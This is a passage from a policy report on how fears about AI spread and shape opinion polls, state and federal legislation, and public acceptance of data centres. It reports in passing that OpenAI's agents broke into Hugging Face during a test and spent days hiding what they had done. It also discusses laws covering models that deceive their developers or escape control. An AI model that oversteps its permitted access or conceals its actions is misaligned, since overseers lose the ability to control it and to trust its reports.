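Social amplification describes much of this well. The resignation injured nobody, but it suggested that the people closest to the technology did not trust its makers. The message also changed as people passed it on. Hubinger's "within the next decade" became "this decade" in paddo's summary, which shortened the timeframe from ten years to about four.

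The clearest sign of an informational cascade came from Musk. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying on a 14 September podcast that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". A listener who treats Musk's statement as independent evidence counts the same testimony twice. But Musk had been giving similar warnings for years, so he had not simply adopted the belief from others.

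Hubinger and Marks fit a cascade less well. They had their own access to the evidence, so they did not have to rely on Coxon, and the belief was not new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Tyler Johnston describes what followed the resignation as a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they already hold once others have done so. That would change what the public knows about expert opinion without changing expert opinion. The Anthropic researchers share an employer, much of their evidence and probably many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected researchers.

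There is little sign that pressure to conform silenced the doubters. They responded within three days, in prominent places, and the president soon sided with them. Pressure may have kept some politicians or people inside the companies quiet, but detecting that would require comparing their public and anonymous statements.

The replies were partly an attempt to make the risk seem smaller by the same means. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts by dozens of accounts critical of AI safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling the advocates a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though others had no known ties. This is good evidence that interested parties promoted the backlash, but weaker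 evidence of coordination, because people who sincerely disagreed would also have posted more that week. Johnston, who sympathizes with the advocates, did not run the same search on their side.

### Do warnings change what people believe?

A large audience does not prove that anyone changed their mind. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. But people can pay more attention to a danger without thinking it more likely.

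In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* explains that some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry throughout.

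This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that stories about extinction use it up, but it only partly answers Albergotti. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there even if every reader can worry about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while a real alarm lasts for weeks.

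Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much stronger exposure to arguments about AI risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

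Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The shift looks large in the median because the survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, and the median crossed from the 40–60% range into the 60–80% one. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

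The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. The Harvard audience started at ten times the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which used a similar question without the "unimpeded" condition. The 70% is therefore almost no evidence of what the general public thinks. The shift is also hard to generalise, because people who come to hear an argument may be more willing to accept it than people who stay at home. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left unimpressed. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to 22%.

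Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and they asked the second set of questions at the event, when people may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker. They acknowledge several of these limits. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. The study is decent evidence that a sustained argument can raise newcomers' estimates immediately, but not that the higher estimates are more accurate or last.

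Believing in a danger also doesn't necessarily lead people to act on it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised study of 3,467 British adults who read about different AI harms. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also compares the roughly 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with the 1,800 signatures on one Pennsylvania petition against a data centre. The experiment is better evidence than this comparison, because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest.

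### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about AI risk has something to gain from being believed, and most groups can gain in either direction.

| | What alarm can bring | What reassurance can bring |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | A reputation for powerful products, and rules that suit firms already following them | Fewer rules and lawsuits, and less nervous customers |
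| Campaigners | Donations, members and access to politicians | The same, for groups that oppose regulation |
| Media | A large audience for a frightening story | Readers who want someone to debunk it |
| Investors | Higher valuations, if buyers take danger as proof of ability | Faster growth and lower costs |

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation receive money, sometimes from people at the same company. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Altman, meanwhile, was telling OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down. By October, funds that favour AI safety rules had become a major force in the American midterm elections.

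Companies that warn about their own products attract the most suspicion. A firm that says its model could take over the internet is also telling investors that the model is extraordinarily capable. Quartz made this point about an earlier essay by Amodei, reading it as "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. In September Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Judd Legum called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its models.

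In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that the proposed rules would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that, whatever the motive, fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

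Amodei's defenders can reply that warnings are an odd way to sell a product, since they invite regulation, give lawyers something to quote and may frighten customers. Amodei's concern also predates Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021. He recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI risks by 2016. The marketing charge fits Coxon least, since he left two months before his shares in the company vested, according to press accounts that Goertzel repeats.

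### The case of GPT-2

Critics often trace the practice of promoting AI by stressing its dangers back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei worked there. The company published only a small version and withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the decision brought the model more press coverage than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

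Andrew Sharp cites the episode against Amodei as a case of insiders believing that a fairly harmless model was too dangerous to release. In hindsight he has a point about the model, because the full version has been public since 2019 without any known disaster. But OpenAI claimed less than the retelling suggests. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It reported no strong evidence of misuse just as it was releasing the full version, so that finding covered only the smaller ones. The worry about text generators in general has also proved better founded than the worry about GPT-2, as fraudsters now use later models for several of the purposes OpenAI listed. Delaying one model for nine months was a modest precaution, and it could have been both sincere and good publicity.

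### Why a motive does not settle the matter

A speaker's motive affects how strongly their statement counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI danger is serious, and then hears a company leader warn of it. If the leader would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 30% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 25% (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27)). If the leader would give it 90% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 10%. A selfish motive can make a warning useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Similarly, an investor's wish for fewer rules can make their reassurance useless as evidence without making the danger more likely.

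Coxon's willingness to give up his shares makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but he could be sincere and still be wrong. Goertzel's claim that Coxon held these views before he joined the industry is about how he came to them, not whether they are true.

A speaker's record is better evidence than their motive if each prediction could have failed by now. Besides GPT-2, Sharp cites Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs, and his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. The jobs forecast allowed up to five years, and no single outcome could refute the estimate. The botnet warning is easier to check. If by September 2027 AI systems are still nowhere near able to take over the internet, and companies have not slowed down, people will have good reason to trust Amodei's next forecast less.

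## How perceived risk turns into law

A fear can be widespread for years without changing any law. Voters have to care enough to reward or punish politicians over it, a legislator has to sponsor a bill, and some event usually has to make the subject a priority. Lobbyists then try to change the text, and the law that passes may address a different danger from the one that worried most people. Researchers have studied several of these steps for AI. They know a fair amount about what people want and what catches a legislator's attention, but much less about what changes votes.

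### Does worry make people want regulation?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and said how strongly they agreed that it requires regulation. Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries, and stronger among people who saw AI as a high risk, even after the researchers controlled for country, age, education, income and political ideology.

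This is a correlation, because the researchers only measured perceived risk and didn't change it. Fear may well make people want rules, but a general dislike of AI could also explain both answers, as in the Aachen study, or wanting rules could lead people to see more risk. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to raise or lower perceived risk in a randomly chosen group and see whether support for regulation changed too. Lundgren and Tallberg write that perceptions of risk "shape" preferences, but this part of their design can't show that.

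In one survey experiment, each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%, against 44% for innovation).

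That result is causal because the aims were randomly assigned to the proposals. But stating a preference required no sacrifice from respondents, and they chose innovation over safety in about four in ten of those direct comparisons. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, the group from which most legislators come.

### Does worry change votes?

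People who want AI regulation can still base their vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite NBC exit polls from the November 2026 midterm elections, in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Yet Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observe that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Both can be true because a voter may call several things major factors, and the poll joined AI to data centres, which some people oppose because of their electricity bills. The figure shows that AI mattered to many voters, but it doesn't measure how many would have voted differently without it.

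Politicians may also respond to public attention between elections. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public posts about AI on Twitter from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts by members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to talk more about it afterwards. This held only for AI in general and its economic side, not for its ethical problems.

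Ethics came up in 28% of posts about AI by members of Congress, but only 5% of the public's. Members seem to have taken their ethical concerns from somewhere other than the public, perhaps from researchers and campaigners. Schiff warns that the method can only suggest causes. Congress as a whole also posted about AI little more than once a day, in years when few voters had used a chatbot.

State legislators take cues from both constituents and national politicians when they choose their priorities, and politically engaged partisans influence them most, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University. A mild worry that most people share may therefore influence legislators less than a strong one that a few people write letters about.

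### Stories and facts in a legislator's inbox

The best experiment on what catches legislators' attention comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all there are. They randomly sent each office a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each email also emphasized either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match, and another was about competition between the United States and China.

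The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended one. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories by 34%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that ethical and economic framings also did equally well, regardless of party. Offices in states with less experience of AI law were more likely to engage.

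A story about one wrongful arrest doesn't show how often facial recognition fails, so a legislator who responds to it is not necessarily attending to the largest assessed risk. But the experiment measured clicks and webinar attendance, not votes. Stories also drew no more engagement than facts, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that legislators respond only to anecdotes. Some of the stories might even have made a reader want less regulation, for fear of losing to China.

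Winning attention is easier than changing minds. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' positions. Lobbying may still work by helping friendly legislators, changing details of a text that few people read, or keeping a bill from reaching a vote. An experiment on stated positions would not detect any of these effects.

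Legislators do not always start from fear. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published them. The committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks, which they often covered only superficially. States had nevertheless enacted more than 131 AI-related laws by 2024, up from one by 2016.

### Three bills about catastrophe

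The best-known state bills on advanced AI began with the worries of specialists. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It was meant to keep AI from helping someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or causing mass casualties through cyberattacks or its own actions. AI safety groups co-sponsored it, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Apart from cybercrime, these were not the harms that most worried the public.

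Supporters could not point to a victim and relied instead on expert judgement and on mechanisms of harm that nobody had demonstrated from end to end. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and in August 2024 Wiener weakened it, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models (the most capable ones), criminal penalties for lying about safety plans, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

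Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even if nobody used them for anything dangerous. He argued that smaller models might be just as harmful, and that the bill might make the public feel safer than it was.

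Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. By then more evidence was available to cite, including developers' own tests suggesting that their models might soon help novices make known biological weapons. The report recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The final text dropped an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030.

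Much the same fears led New York's legislature to pass the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | Harm it targets | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
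| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Do not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of the harm | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
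| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

All four texts address catastrophic risks, but the duties became much lighter. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act required developers to avoid creating the danger, while the laws that were enacted mainly require them to describe how they manage it. These laws are largely evidence-seeking regulation, whose first purpose is to produce information about a risk.

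Industry pressure probably explains part of the change, since companies had fought the stricter duties and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But the governor's experts had also recommended transparency, and we can't tell from the sequence of drafts how much each mattered. Companies and investors also tried to make sponsoring such bills politically risky. Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes AI regulation, chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

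### What a company must report

How much can be learned from SB 53 depends on how it defines an incident. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

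Developers must report harm that results when such a risk comes about. They must also report the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if this results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, they must report it only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The objection to these thresholds is that they exclude serious events of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause might have applied, since the agents spent days trying to hide what they had done, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and lawyers could dispute whether the episode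 showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Liu also describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided the attacker and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, so there was no harm to report.

Near misses like these reveal a weakness before it kills anyone, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of them. A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports, and a small state office might struggle to sort them. A separate, confidential channel for near misses would reduce that problem, though companies would still have to decide which incidents qualify.

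### The Senate after the Hugging Face breach

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that some AI security experts had long expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." The OpenAI breach looked like a candidate. Around the same time, politicians from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to GovTech, would require companies to build a single point from which they can shut down an AI system. On 23 July, six members of the House introduced a bill on testing and reporting, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

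The breach did not inspire most of that second bill, which its sponsors had developed as part of a wider draft released in June. This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's argument, made in the 1980s, that laws tend to change when a recognised problem, which an event can supply, coincides with an already written proposal and a favourable political mood.

The Senate's main response came in September, after OpenAI had published its internal investigation and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that he asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on independent investigators. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation with 16 questions. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and cited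 Anthropic researchers' estimates of human extinction, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). His letter cited both a documented incident and a forecast that nobody can yet check, and it is hard to say which did more to prompt it.

The Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. By 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Solender (2026) attributed this moment to panic in the headline *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

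Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Hawley asked why companies should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, answered that existing negligence and product-liability law might cover some cases. But criminal law usually depends on proving what a person intended, which is difficult when an AI agent acts on its own. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was not careless.

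Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many incidents never become public, which would leave legislators guessing how common they are.

Senators also weighed the fear of AI against the fear of falling behind China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, warned that China might not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Falling behind is also a perceived risk, and in Liu's account of the exchange, neither side offered an estimate of it.

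### Where federal law stands in December 2026

None of this has yet produced a general federal law on the safety of advanced AI. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September, and most have gone no further than introduction.

The most developed plan is the Great American AI Act, a June draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers. The legal research institute LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should pass it only with a narrower block and stronger federal powers.

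Several federal plans have failed because they would have blocked state AI laws. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium proposed by the Trump administration. A later attempt to add a block to a defence bill failed after opposition from state legislators, parents, unions and religious leaders, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Fear of AI therefore helped preserve state laws, though it did not produce a national one.

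Democrats will control both chambers from January. Van Hollen has made AI regulation central to his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as the party's Senate leader (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). In a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, Senator John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting too slowly (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a special committee on AI and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

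Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in a full Senate. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favours light rules because President Trump wants to keep regulation light.

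### Why majorities do not always get their way

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But to pass a law, legislators have to decide who tests the models, who pays for damage and whether states may go further, and people who agree that AI needs guardrails often disagree about these questions. One person counted in the 91% may want to ban deepfakes, while another may want to halt the training of new models.

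The costs and benefits also fall on different people. A reporting duty may cost one company millions, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists, while each member of the public gets only a slightly lower risk of harm. Opponents need to block a bill only once, whether in committee, on the floor or at the president's desk. Congress had trouble regulating technology long before the current alarm. ABC News reports that a bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly, and that Congress did little with a 2024 Senate report recommending $32 billion for AI development and safeguards.

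These obstacles slow the response to both false alarms and real dangers, and they favour whoever is best organised, regardless of the evidence.

### A ban on nudification apps

The European Union acted much faster against apps that turn photographs into fake nudes. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it often did so publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban, and the EU added one to its AI Act in summer 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification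 apps starts applying* (2026).

With AI-generated fake nudes, the public feared a harm that was already documented, and legislators passed laws against it. It was easy to understand how the harm happened, the victims were identifiable, and hardly anyone would defend the product. Legislators did not need a forecast or a threshold of 50 deaths. Most AI companies also had little to lose, because few of them depend on income from fake nudes.

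The same package of amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An applicant rejected by a biased system may never find out, and complying would cost many firms money. Widespread public concern about bias did not prevent the delay.

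Even Congress has gone further on sexual deepfakes than on most AI issues. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. On 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue. But in August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

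The European ban may be harder to enforce than to pass, because people can run image models on their own computers and an app's makers can operate from outside the EU. If schools and police forces receive as many complaints about fake nudes in late 2027 as they do now, the ban will have done little about the harm.

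## How perceived risk affects use and acceptance

Fear of AI can change what people buy and what companies manage to build, whether or not a law passes. "Acceptance" can mean using a product, approving of the technology, or tolerating its facilities nearby. A nurse might draft emails with a chatbot every day, tell a pollster that AI is bad for the country, and sign a petition against a data centre planned nearby (a building full of computers that run AI and other online services). The nurse can be sincere in all three, so a poll on one kind of acceptance is a poor guide to the other two.

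### More use, no less worry

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks how US adults feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Another Pew report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of US adults who use ChatGPT.

| | More concerned than excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | not yet released |
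| 2022 | 38% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Use and concern have both risen since 2021, but nearly all the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out. Concern has been flat since then, while use of ChatGPT has more than doubled. Use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question in between.

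Other pollsters report different levels and trends. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Wording probably explains much of the gap between 39% and 55%, because Gallup let people answer "equal amounts" and 52% did. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

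The alarm of September 2026 hardly moved these broad measures. The harm figure was 53% in Quinnipiac's next poll, of 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, while 8% said it was advancing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Worry about particular dangers may still have grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* describes a change in September. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single reading can't show a rise.

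Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of them call its present effect on society negative and 10% call it positive. It also finds that people in Britain, Canada and Australia, like Americans, are more nervous and less excited than most. The underlying 32-country survey found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Gault's (2026) *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to fear it more.

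Within the United States, by contrast, people who use AI more tend to expect less harm from it and trust it more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, based on a summer 2026 survey, reports that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. So the comparison between countries can't show that using AI makes people afraid, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, including how many office jobs they could lose.

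People who already like AI are more likely to start using it, so users' lower pessimism doesn't prove that use reassures people. The flat national trend doesn't settle the question either. If use did reassure people, and the 16% of Americans who took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026 moved from the non-users' level of pessimism to the light users', a 14-point drop, national pessimism would fall by only about 2 points (0.16 × 14), too little for most polls to detect.

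### Why people use what they distrust

One reason people use AI despite fearing it is that they get the benefits themselves, while many of the harms fall on society. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Three in ten adults (about six in ten chatbot users) said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. An accountant who believes AI will destroy jobs in her profession may still save an hour a week with it. If she refuses to use it, she loses the hour and saves nobody's job, because her competitors will keep using it. Millions of people can reason this way and end up using a technology they would vote to slow down.

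Some people also have little choice about using AI. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries, often unrequested, that appear above search results. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, and some of their managers presumably expect it.

People can also sensibly use a tool they don't trust much if they check its answers. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. The same poll asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, and 81% still wanted both the AI and a human to read them. Two readers may catch more errors than one, which could explain this preference, though one of Quinnipiac's computer scientists attributed it to a lack of trust.

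Companies therefore can't treat rising use as a vote of approval, and critics can't count on disapproval to shrink the market.

### Testing the fears about data centres

Opposition to new data centres has grown without a similar change in opinion about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey from early 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area. By the summer 61% did, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). Opposition was similar among heavy users of AI (60%) and people who never used it (64%).

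When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local AI data centre for their reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. Those were the only three options, so respondents could not say that they objected to AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 24% named blackouts as their top concern.

Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of cooling water. Estimates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, imply that generating electricity for data centres uses about 4.5 millilitres of water per watt-hour, which brings the total to roughly 1.35 millilitres per prompt. A hundred prompts would use 135 millilitres, less than a standard American shower uses in one second. Even a long task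 that used a thousand times as much as one prompt would use about nine seconds' worth. On these figures, the fear that individual queries drain rivers is wrong, though some of the figures come from Google, which has an interest in reporting low ones.

However, a town has to supply a whole site. A site drawing 50 megawatts all year would use 438 million kilowatt-hours, as much electricity as about 40,000 American homes. At the 2023 average of roughly 0.37 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, it would also need about 120,000 gallons of water a day, as much as 400 homes. Nationally, data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, and golf courses use around 30 times that.

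Fear about data centres' water use is justified in some places, though averages don't show it. A one-gigawatt site would need as much water as 8,000 homes, and some cooling systems use several times their average on the hottest days, when other demand for water is also high. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's supply. The fear is most justified for large sites that use evaporative cooling and rely on small or dry water systems. There is little reason for it where the supply is ample or the operator cools with air, although air cooling usually takes more electricity.

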